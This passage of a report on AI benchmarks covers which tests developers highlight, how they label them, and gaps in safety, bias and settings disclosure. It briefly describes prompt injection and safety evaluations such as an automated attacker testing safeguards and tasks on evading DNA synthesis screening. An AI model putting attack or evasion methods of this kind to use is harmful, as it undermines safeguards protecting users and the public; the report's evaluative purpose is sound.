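| 5 | AIME 2024 | The same mathematics contest, a year earlier | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
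| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions that include images | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Bugs to fix in real software projects | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written academic questions | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

AIME 2025 ranks third in each of the four groups but first overall, because each of the other two leading benchmarks rarely appears in one of the groups. LiveCodeBench ranks first among open-weight models but 14th among closed ones, and MMLU-Pro falls from second to 16th. Since open-weight models make up two thirds of the sample, the overall ranking favours the benchmarks their developers report. Developers of closed models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell, report GPQA Diamond most often, then MMMU.

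### A long tail

Most of the 231 benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer. Of these, 89 (38.5% of the total) appeared in just one release, and the other 57 appeared in more than one release from the same developer. Only about 17 benchmarks appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 developers.

Many of the announcements analysed left out even the most highlighted benchmarks. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of them, the tenth most highlighted benchmark (a translation of the general-knowledge exam MMLU into other languages) in 24.5%, and the 15th (another mathematics contest) in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow only very limited comparison between models.

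That conclusion is probably right, but the 63.2% figure overstates the problem. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a video benchmark is irrelevant to a programming model. Developers also need time to adopt new benchmarks, and 28.1% of these came out during 2025 itself. If a benchmark came out in November, a second user had at most two months to adopt it. A more informative figure would be the number of benchmarks shared by two rival models released in the same month.

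### From mathematics to agents

Baack and colleagues labeled the benchmarks by what their creators claim to measure. Mathematics was the most common label, applying to 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks. They report its share as 41.7% because a benchmark can have several labels, and mathematics accounts for 10 of the 24 labels on those 15 benchmarks.

Some of the ten are doubtful as tests of mathematics. The GPQA paper's breakdown of the questions in GPQA Diamond lists only chemistry, physics and biology, and other benchmarks are broad exams in which mathematics is one subject among many. Only four of the 15 consist entirely of mathematics: the two AIME sets, the contest set HMMT 2025 and an older collection called MATH. That is still more than the three for coding, and Baack and colleagues found that the broad exams also lean towards science and mathematics.

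Contest problems are convenient for benchmark makers because competitions produce new ones every year, each with a short, known answer that a program can check. That doesn't make them a fair sample of the reasoning people do at work. A model's skill on contest problems may differ from its skill on problems where part of the job is deciding what counts as an answer.

During 2025 developers began to shift from such tests towards "agentic" tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with software tools. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the data date from 2025, as do seven of the 13 for coordinating tools. The older categories have fewer benchmarks from 2025 than from 2024: 8 compared with 14 in mathematics, 7 compared with 9 in coding, and 9 compared with 12 in general reasoning and knowledge.

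Part of that fall occurred because developers had less time to adopt the newest tests. But the same was true of the planning and tool benchmarks, and reporting of those still increased. Mentions in announcements moved in the same direction over the year.

### Who writes the tests

Companies now employ a larger share of benchmark authors than universities do. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks released in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. The shift was larger in the benchmarks that Western developers used, where the industry share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025 releases. Government employees made up less than 0.5% of authors.

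These are percentages of individual authors, so a benchmark with a hundred authors affects them far more than one with five. "Industry" also covers companies with different incentives. Those that sell models have an obvious interest in the result of a test, while those that buy models, or test them as a business, may want the most accurate result they can get.

Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, about 16% of the total. This is a more direct sign of a conflict of interest. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. The practice appears to be growing, since 52.8% of the 36 date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the data.

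A developer's own benchmark can be difficult for its models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far lower on OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench than on the original. The risk is that a developer already knows what its models tend to do well and may choose tasks of that kind without intending to. Rivals have little reason to report their scores on such a benchmark, so nobody learns whether the tasks favour one company's training methods.

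### One benchmark, several labels

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of "code capabilities", but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence of skill at agent tasks. Some companies changed how they labeled it between releases. xAI switched from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba listed it under following instructions, "post-training" (the later stages of a model's training) and "text". Baack and colleagues report similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks in their data.

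Some of the remaining 46.3% are table headings, such as "text" and "post-training", rather than competing claims about what a benchmark measures. The 53.7% also depends on judgement, because one person assigned the categories and colleagues reviewed them. No second person categorized them independently, which would have shown how often two people agree.

People expect reasoning ability, unlike coding ability, to carry over to law, medicine and everything else. Anyone who moves LiveCodeBench from "coding" to "reasoning" is therefore making a claim that needs much more evidence, without adding any.

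Developers also describe GPQA Diamond in different ways. Anthropic had linked it to graduate-level reasoning. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro described it as a test of "scientific knowledge" and used "reasoning" for Humanity's Last Exam instead, according to the transcription in timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025). Google's label for GPQA Diamond is easier to defend than Anthropic's.

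### The releases of late 2026

Developers now release models so often that any list of their favourite benchmarks dates quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Gemini 4 Neon came a day later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

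Google DeepMind lists 17 benchmarks on its page for Gemini 4. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) counts 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2. Franzen counts 15 rows because AA-Briefcase has two scoring methods. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names six benchmarks that OpenAI emphasized for GPT-6.2.

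The first seven rows of the next table list tests that at least two of the three companies report, and each filled cell names the model tested. The Google column includes every benchmark on the Gemini 4 page. The other two columns include only benchmarks that the companies or reviewers highlight, so an empty cell there does not necessarily mean the company skipped the test.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
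|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Engineering and science tasks at a command line | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code good enough to merge into a real project | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Software engineering | Fable 5.2 | | Gemini 4 Carbon |
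| AutomationBench | Automate business processes | Fable 5.2 | | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in many steps | | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at a command line | | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Others | | AA-Briefcase, CyScenarioBench, GDPval-AA, Remote Labor Index, RoboDojo | Harvey LAB-AA, LifeVal, Vals Science Index | AA Index, Vals Index, SWE-sweep, OSWorld-2.1, Vending-Bench 2, Chartography, Blueprint-Bench 2, GraphWalks, RiemannBench, CWE-bench, SEC-bench Pro |

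Only Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ExploitGym have an entry in every column, and only because the table includes the earlier models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September. Each of the five benchmarks below them has entries from two companies. This is more overlap than the 2025 figures might suggest, but the three companies are direct competitors with similar products, while Baack and colleagues' sample was far more mixed.

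When two companies do report the same benchmark, their figures often match. Google and Anthropic both report 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Carbon on FrontierSWE 2. On ExploitGym, Google reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, the same figure OpenAI published.

Results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by about two points in OpenAI's table. In Google's table, which uses results from Artificial Analysis, it led by about seven, 59.1% to 52.0%. Both tables cover the same models and benchmark, so the difference must come from how each tester ran them or from chance. A buyer choosing between the two models might regard them as nearly equal or see a clear winner, depending on which table they read.

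Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different tasks. Franzen reports that laboratories ran different sets of tasks under the name CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, so Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is only approximate. Readers who overlook version numbers can also be misled. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, which would look like a large decline if both scores were taken to be from the same version.

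Developers also still label the same benchmark differently. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents Agents' Last Exam as a test of multi-step professional workflows. Google lists it under "Computer use" and has a separate category for knowledge work. A model could fail because it cannot find the right button or because it doesn't understand accounting, and the two labels suggest different explanations for the same score.

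Several of the new tests come from companies that sell products for the kind of work being tested. FrontierCode was made by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software automates office tasks, and Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, bears the name of a company that sells AI to law firms. These companies know the work well, so their tasks may cover it better than an exam written by computer scientists, but the tasks will also reflect their own customers and products. Success on AutomationBench, for example, is decent evidence that a model can automate the kind of office tasks Zapier handles, but weaker evidence about office work in general.

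OpenAI now reports costs alongside many of its benchmark claims. According to Newsroom America, it said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. It also said that Fable's results exclude nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Cost is useful to buyers and was missing from most older tables. Reporting it also lets a developer claim an advantage for a model that only equals its rival's score. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

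### What happened to the old favourites

None of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 appears in Google's table for Gemini 4. A year earlier, the model card for Gemini 3 Pro included at least three of them, with scores of 95.0% on AIME 2025, 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam.

The other two companies kept reporting some of the 15 benchmarks for longer. In June 2026 Anthropic still reported Mythos 5's scores on SWE-bench Verified (95.5%), GPQA Diamond (94.1%) and Humanity's Last Exam (59.0%). A summary of those results on the site jc-aiwiki marks GPQA Diamond as "saturated". OpenAI reported GPQA Diamond once more in September, for GPT-6 Astra. Press accounts of the Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 launches mention none of the 15, although the longer system cards may still include a few.

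For most of these tests, saturation is a sufficient explanation. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In Google's November 2025 table, Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by one point, less than a third of a problem. By then, the benchmark was almost useless for determining which model was better at mathematics.

Google's new choices leave far more room for scores to improve. Of the 15 rows in its Gemini 4 table scored as percentages, only one, a test of finding paths through very long documents, has a best score above 90%. The best score on SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark, is 9.6%. Mathematics is down to one row, RiemannBench, while agentic coding has three rows and computer use and knowledge work have two each. The change that Baack and colleagues saw beginning in 2025 has progressed considerably in a year.

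Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern less well. The best score in June was 59.0%, which left plenty of room for models to differ, yet Google left it out of its October table. Models may have improved greatly over the summer, or Google may have lost confidence in the answer key, which outside reviewers had criticized. Closed academic questions may also no longer have suited the product Google wanted to describe.

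A benchmark can now go from too hard to too easy between two models from the same company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. A developer may feature such a test in one announcement and have almost no improvement left to report in the next. This may have happened to some of the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once in 2025, although most were probably just too specialized to be widely used.

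### Stories of progress, or new tests for new abilities

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements are more "flexible narrative devices" that companies use to tell a story of progress than standard measuring tools. They point to the growing share of industry authors, the tests that developers build for their own models, and the shift towards skills that fit the industry's talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the work people do. They argue that a company implies its model is closer to replacing human labour when it chooses benchmarks said to track progress towards AGI.

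The change in benchmarks may also have an innocent explanation, since new abilities need new tests. Measuring how well a chatbot ran a business for a simulated year would have been pointless in 2023, because no chatbot could do it. Companies now sell models for long unsupervised jobs, and a buyer learns more from a test of such jobs than from a school mathematics contest.

Much of the evidence fits technical and commercial explanations equally well. Developers would be expected to move to agent tasks if models had gained new skills, but also if companies wanted to impress employers. The rise in industry authors could reflect commercial influence or just the cost of building realistic tests. Saturation favours the technical explanation, since a developer that reported only AIME and GPQA scores would be publishing noise.

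The labels are harder to excuse, because LiveCodeBench remained a set of programming problems while its heading changed from coding to reasoning to cost-efficient intelligence. No new ability can explain the change. The companies seem to have described the test to suit what they wanted to say about the model. This is the best support in the data for the idea that benchmarks serve as a narrative device, and it concerns how scores are interpreted more than which tests are chosen.

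Developers come out well in their own tables. One of Anthropic's two new models leads in most rows of its launch table, and a Google model leads in 15 of the 17 rows on the Gemini 4 page. This is partly because each company compares a new model with rivals that are weeks or months old. Both companies also publish results in which they lose, which suggests that they don't choose results only to look good. When Google announced Neon, it reported that the model ranked third on one general index and second on another, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

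Still, selection can mislead even when every figure is accurate. Suppose a developer tests its own model and an equally good rival on 40 benchmarks. Its model will come out ahead on about 20 of them by chance, so the developer could publish a 15-row table that shows only wins. Readers could rule this out only if they knew which tests the developer had run. Baack and colleagues' data don't include that information, because they cover only what companies chose to publish.

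A company's reasons for reporting a benchmark don't change what the benchmark measures. A FrontierCode score reported for purely commercial reasons is just as good or bad a guide to mergeable code as one reported for any other reason. The whole table is misleading as a picture of a model's general ability, though, because a company with an interest in the results chose which benchmarks to include.

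Fable 5.2 may be a small example of a developer leaving out an unfavorable result. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still does better than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and on the version of AA-Briefcase in which a judge compares finished pieces of work. Franzen's tally of Anthropic's launch table lists only two losses for Fable 5.2, the one on AA-Briefcase and one to Google. If both are right, the GDPval-AA result was probably not in the table that most people saw.

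## What release documents leave out

None of the 231 benchmarks that companies advertised in 2025 tested a model for bias, harm or safety. Baack and colleagues found no tests of how a model portrays race and gender, for example, or of whether it resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page the model reads. They add that companies usually put such results in model cards, which are less visible to the public and which they left out of their data.

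The line is less clear for hacking, because a high score can make a product both more attractive and more dangerous. Google includes ExploitGym, which tests hacking skill, among the results it advertises for Gemini 4. Anthropic puts the same benchmark in the cyber risk section of its system card.

### Public and private safety tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how much testing an announcement can omit. About 125 of its pages cover risk, safety and alignment. Outsiders can obtain the items for only some of the tests. The table groups a selection of the tests by who built them.

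| Origin | Test | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | ExploitGym | Attacks on 869 known software flaws |
| Public benchmark | ExploitBench | How far the model gets in attacking known flaws |
| Public benchmark | BBQ | Social bias in multiple-choice answers |
| Outside partners | Virology Capabilities Test | Virology questions that include images |
| Outside partners | Long-form virology tasks | Planning the steps needed to acquire a dangerous virus |
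| Outside partners | Firefox 147 | Attacks on an old version of Mozilla's browser |
| Anthropic | OSS-Fuzz | Finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software without hints |
| Anthropic | rewind-attacker | Whether safeguards hold against an automated attacker with 400 calls to the model |
| Anthropic | Harmful requests | Whether the model declines harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages |

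Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, including the public ones. To check a score, an outsider needs access to the model as well as the test items. The ExploitGym result comes from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers directly only to vetted people and organizations. Scoring also requires deciding whether each attack used the intended flaw, and Mythos 5.1 judged its own attacks. Anthropic disclosed this, so readers can discount the score if they suspect this made the grading too lenient.

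With private tests, readers have to trust the grading as well. On single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on Anthropic's own site. Anthropic says it grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. In one failure, the model refused to name a drug dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Some public health workers would call that a good answer. Readers would need the prompts and responses to work out how many of the failures were of this kind.

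Private tests can also change from one card to the next. For rewind-attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and switched to a newer model to detect cheating. It then reran the test on four models, so the scores in this card can be compared with one another but not with those in earlier cards.

The card includes evidence against some of Anthropic's own tests, which announcements rarely do. In one test, the model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work in a real organism, and plans to drop the test.

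Outside testers provide some independent evidence. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and never got a complete working attack from that model alone. However, other researchers can't repeat the exercise without the same tasks.

### One benchmark for bias

The usual public test of social bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype.

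Desai and colleagues list which of the 56 benchmarks in their study appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three releases reported BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark listed for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. They list none for the other eight releases, which came from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though some of those may have used a test outside the 56.

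BBQ produces both an accuracy score and a bias score, and companies more often report accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model's mistakes follow stereotypes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. One picks the stereotyped person every time it makes a mistake, and the other picks either person equally often. Their accuracy is identical, although only the first shows a consistent bias. Desai and colleagues also doubt that BBQ accuracy measures bias at all, because models' rankings on it look more like their rankings on reasoning tests.

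### Seven kinds of social impact

Bias is one of seven dimensions in Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, the first large study of how developers report a model's effects on society. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models up to the third quarter of 2025, and scored each from 0 to 3 on every dimension:

- 0 for no mention, or only a generic one
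- 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X"
- 2 for a concrete result without much detail on the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand or reproduce the evaluation

A developer could score 1 for environmental and financial costs by reporting the hardware or running time, so that someone else could estimate the cost. The table shows how many reports scored zero.

| Dimension | What it covers | Reports scoring zero |
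|---|---|---|
| Data and content moderation labor | Pay and conditions of people who label data and review harmful content | 91.9% |
| Privacy and data protection | Leaks of personal or protected information | 82.8% |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations with social groups | 67.2% |
| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Energy use and emissions from training and running the model | 58.6% |
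| Financial costs | What it costs to train and run the model | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, targeted violence and culturally offensive material | 50.0% |

Even these figures overstate how much developers disclose, since one vague sentence was enough to avoid a zero. Reuel and colleagues also scored only disclosure, not whether the evaluations were sound, so a developer could earn a 3 for thoroughly describing a test that measures the wrong thing.

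They also gathered 248 sources published after release, mostly independent papers and leaderboards. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 on the same scale, against 0.77 for developers' own. Much of this gap comes from coverage, not rigor. A developer's report scored zero on every dimension it left out, while an independent paper on bias wasn't marked down for leaving out carbon emissions. Based on the paper's averages for each sector, developers' release reports scored about 1.7 on the dimensions they did address. That is still well below 2.64, but the study accepted only peer-reviewed independent papers, which gave them another advantage.

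Independent researchers can't fill every gap. The study found 1,388 third-party evaluations of sensitive content but none of labor, because only the developer knows who labeled its data and what they earned. One developer also told the interviewers that some computing providers won't reveal even a data center's zip code, which makes it hard to work out how much energy a model used. Third parties also concentrate on well-known models, so a little-known one may get no scrutiny at all.

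The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for releases in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. New companies joining the sample could account for part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, reported on bias and harm in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The overall trend for bias is less steady. The average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next, when the sample had only 11 releases.

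Anthropic's nine releases in the study scored an average of zero on environmental costs and labor. The table of contents of its September 2026 card lists no section on energy, emissions or privacy. The card has a 27-page assessment of the model's own welfare and a single paragraph on crowd workers, in which Anthropic states a commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces but gives no wages or hours.

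### Scores without their settings

Readers may also lack the information they need to interpret the scores that developers do publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is and presents a standard record that joins a score to a description of the benchmark, the conditions of the run and the organization that reported it. For example, the record for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The record also flags missing settings, thin documentation, and results that conflict or come from only one source.

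In June 2026 the researchers applied this record to a corpus of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from public leaderboards, contributors, and a community repository that converts the output of several testing programs into one format. The researchers then matched up different names for the same model or benchmark.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal set of settings needed to rerun the test. For every test, that set included the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of agents also needed the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but none of the agent results included either the evaluation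 plan or the limits.

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%. That rate was 52% (94 of 181) in a narrower set of comparisons between organizations on the same metric.

The 98.2% figure doesn't mean that nobody checks the leading models, because a corpus of 5,816 models must include many that few people use and that only one leaderboard may test. The way people assembled the corpus may also explain some of the missing settings. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries contained none. The zero suggests that some contributors copied scores from summary tables without the footnotes. Anthropic, for example, publishes its usual effort level and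 number of trials. But a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard lacks the missing setting whether the developer never published it or a contributor left it out.

### Why a missing setting affects validity

The settings are part of the test. Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of mathematics problems when its answers have to be short, and 85% when they can be any length. Both scores are correct, but they come from different tests, and the first partly measures how well the model works briefly. A reader who sees only "70%" can't tell whether the model failed to solve the other problems or reached the length limit on half of them. Without the settings, an argument of the kind Kane proposed, which leads step by step from a score to a conclusion, has no defined test to start from.

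The prompt can matter even more. Desai and colleagues had a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, classify online comments as "True" or "False". Without examples or special instructions, the scoring program could read almost none of the model's answers. When they added an instruction to reply only "True" or "False", it could read almost all of them. The model and comments were unchanged, so the first result mainly showed that the model did not use the required format without being told to. Stronger models may well do so more often. Even so, the *Evaluation Cards* audit does not include the prompt among its minimal settings, so some results that passed might still be impossible to reproduce.

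Changes in settings can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers the differences too small to affect its risk assessment, which seems reasonable, but anyone comparing the two models needs to know which version produced each score.

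Some omissions are harmless. For example, several of OpenAI's reasoning models accept only one temperature, so a report can leave it out without losing information. A developer that publishes every setting makes its test reproducible, but the test may still not be a valid measure of reasoning or safety.

### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models at companies and nonprofits. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of staff or good methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. A lack of methods may explain why developers say little about privacy or labor, but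 it doesn't explain well why they report less about environmental impact than they did a few years earlier.

Companies have better reasons to keep test items private. One is concern about contamination, which led OpenAI to assemble its own new tasks for ExploitBench. Another is misuse, since a published list of harmful requests and the answers that got past the safeguards would help people who want to cause harm. In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for flaws in fully patched software, so a successful answer may expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. Privacy can also matter, since Anthropic drew some of its cyber tests from its users' traffic.

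These arguments all support withholding questions and answers. They are much weaker reasons for withholding settings, grading rules or the number of items, most of which a company could publish without revealing any questions. They don't justify withholding information about energy use or data workers' pay.

Length is a more practical constraint on what release documents include. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious tests for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. It also puts its full argument about risk in a separate report, which it doesn't reissue with every model. Cards of more than 200 pages still appear so often that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, concentrates on what has changed since earlier models.

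Policy specialists told Reuel and colleagues that people in their field have little time to piece together technical results. *Evaluation Cards* therefore offers two views of the same record. Readers first see a summary view, with a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The research view lists each missing setting by name.

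## What reviews of benchmark papers find

A benchmark's settings show how a developer ran it, but readers have to go to the paper that introduced the benchmark to learn why its scores should count as a measure of reasoning or anything else. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 such papers, all on tests for language models.

### How the reviewers worked

The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded articles that did not introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. In a hand-checked sample of 50 articles, the model had wrongly discarded one of the nine relevant ones, so the review probably missed some benchmarks.

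The experts worked from a codebook, a fixed list of questions covering the phenomenon, task, metric and claims in each paper. The questions included whether the paper defines what it measures, whether that definition is widely agreed on, where the items came from, whether the creators compare models with people, and whether they give their own evidence that the benchmark is valid. One expert coded each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

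Two reviewers independently coded 46 randomly chosen papers to check how much the results depended on who did the coding. The last column of the table shows how often they agreed or, where they could tick several options, the average overlap between their choices.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% | 54% |
| A contested definition, among papers that give one | 47.8% | 49% |
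| Convenience sampling, at least in part | 39.3% | 38% |
| Items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% | 54% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks' results | 35.2% | 61% |
| A human baseline | 32.4% | 80% |
| The creators' own evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not given |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Reviewers usually agreed on whether a paper had a human baseline, which is easy to check. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether it defined the phenomenon it tested. Two people who each said yes to a random 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time, so the 78.2% figure is weak evidence of how many papers define their phenomenon. Bean and colleagues also measured agreement with a correction for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The average across all 30 questions was 0.52, which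 they call moderate, but the definition question scored 0.07.

### Definitions, items and evidence

If the figures in the table are roughly right, only about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the review, says around half of the benchmarks test abstract ideas "without clearly defining" them. That description doesn't distinguish contested definitions from missing ones. A missing definition is the worse fault, because a contested one can still be clear.

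In 12.3% of papers, the only sampling method was convenience sampling, which means using items because they are easy to get. Another 27.0% combined it with other methods. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. Reusing items from older benchmarks or published exams is also common. The review puts the share of papers that do this at 42.6% in one place and at 38.2% in another, where the figure includes human exams. Reused items may already be in a model's training data, and someone else chose them for another purpose.

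Scoring was more uniform, as 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching with a stored answer at least in part. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0% of the benchmarks, and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. An example would be comparing a model's medical exam scores with how well it supports doctors in practice.

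Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence of validity. Often this was an argument about design, for example that a test used real programming tasks and so reflected real programming. Such an argument may be weak, and a paper without one may still contain a valid test. A simple set of addition problems measures addition whether or not its creators explain why. The 53.4% figure therefore measures how often papers justify their benchmarks, not how many of the benchmarks are valid.

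Reviewers judged that the claims in 435 papers stayed within the scope of the definition used, while those in 18 did not. They agreed with each other on this question 93% of the time. The number that did not may be low partly because a vague definition is hard to exceed. But the result also suggests that some overreach happens later, when other people cite the benchmark, as when developers reclassified LiveCodeBench from "coding" to "reasoning".

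The 445 benchmarks are also a different set from the ones that developers report. The review left out tests that companies released without a conference paper, and many of the benchmarks in the late 2026 announcements come from companies. AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, both popular in 2025, appeared after the review's cut-off date. The review also counted every paper once, however widely its benchmark was used. The benchmarks that developers report could be better or worse than the average conference benchmark.

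### Eight recommendations and one benchmark

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They chose GSM8K partly because it already follows several of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | GSM8K as it is | What they would change |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its creators describe informal reasoning, tested with basic arithmetic problems | Find out how much of the difficulty comes from reading and how much from logic |
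| Measure only that phenomenon | Models also need to calculate correctly | Let models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates |
| Choose representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the items | Add reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the items were new | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | The test has no held-out questions | Keep some questions private and add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps reveal whether the test is in training data |
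| Use statistics to compare models | Its creators reported several runs with standard deviations | Nothing |
| Analyse errors | No analysis | Sort wrong answers by type |
| Justify construct validity | Its creators compared it with earlier mathematics sets | Explain how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

The second change would let models leave the arithmetic to the scoring program. Suppose a question asks how many rolls a baker needs to fill 17 boxes of 24. Under exact matching, a model that sets up the problem correctly but calculates 17 × 24 as 398 gets no credit, the same as a model that added 17 and 24. If the model could answer "17 × 24", the scoring program would work out 408 and mark the answer right. The score would then depend less on arithmetic and more on whether the model set up the problem correctly. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator for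 this reason, but other testers may not, so Bean and colleagues want the fix built into the benchmark. However, new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones.

They consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less comfortable when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning". For contested terms like this, they suggest saying what does *not* count, for example that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

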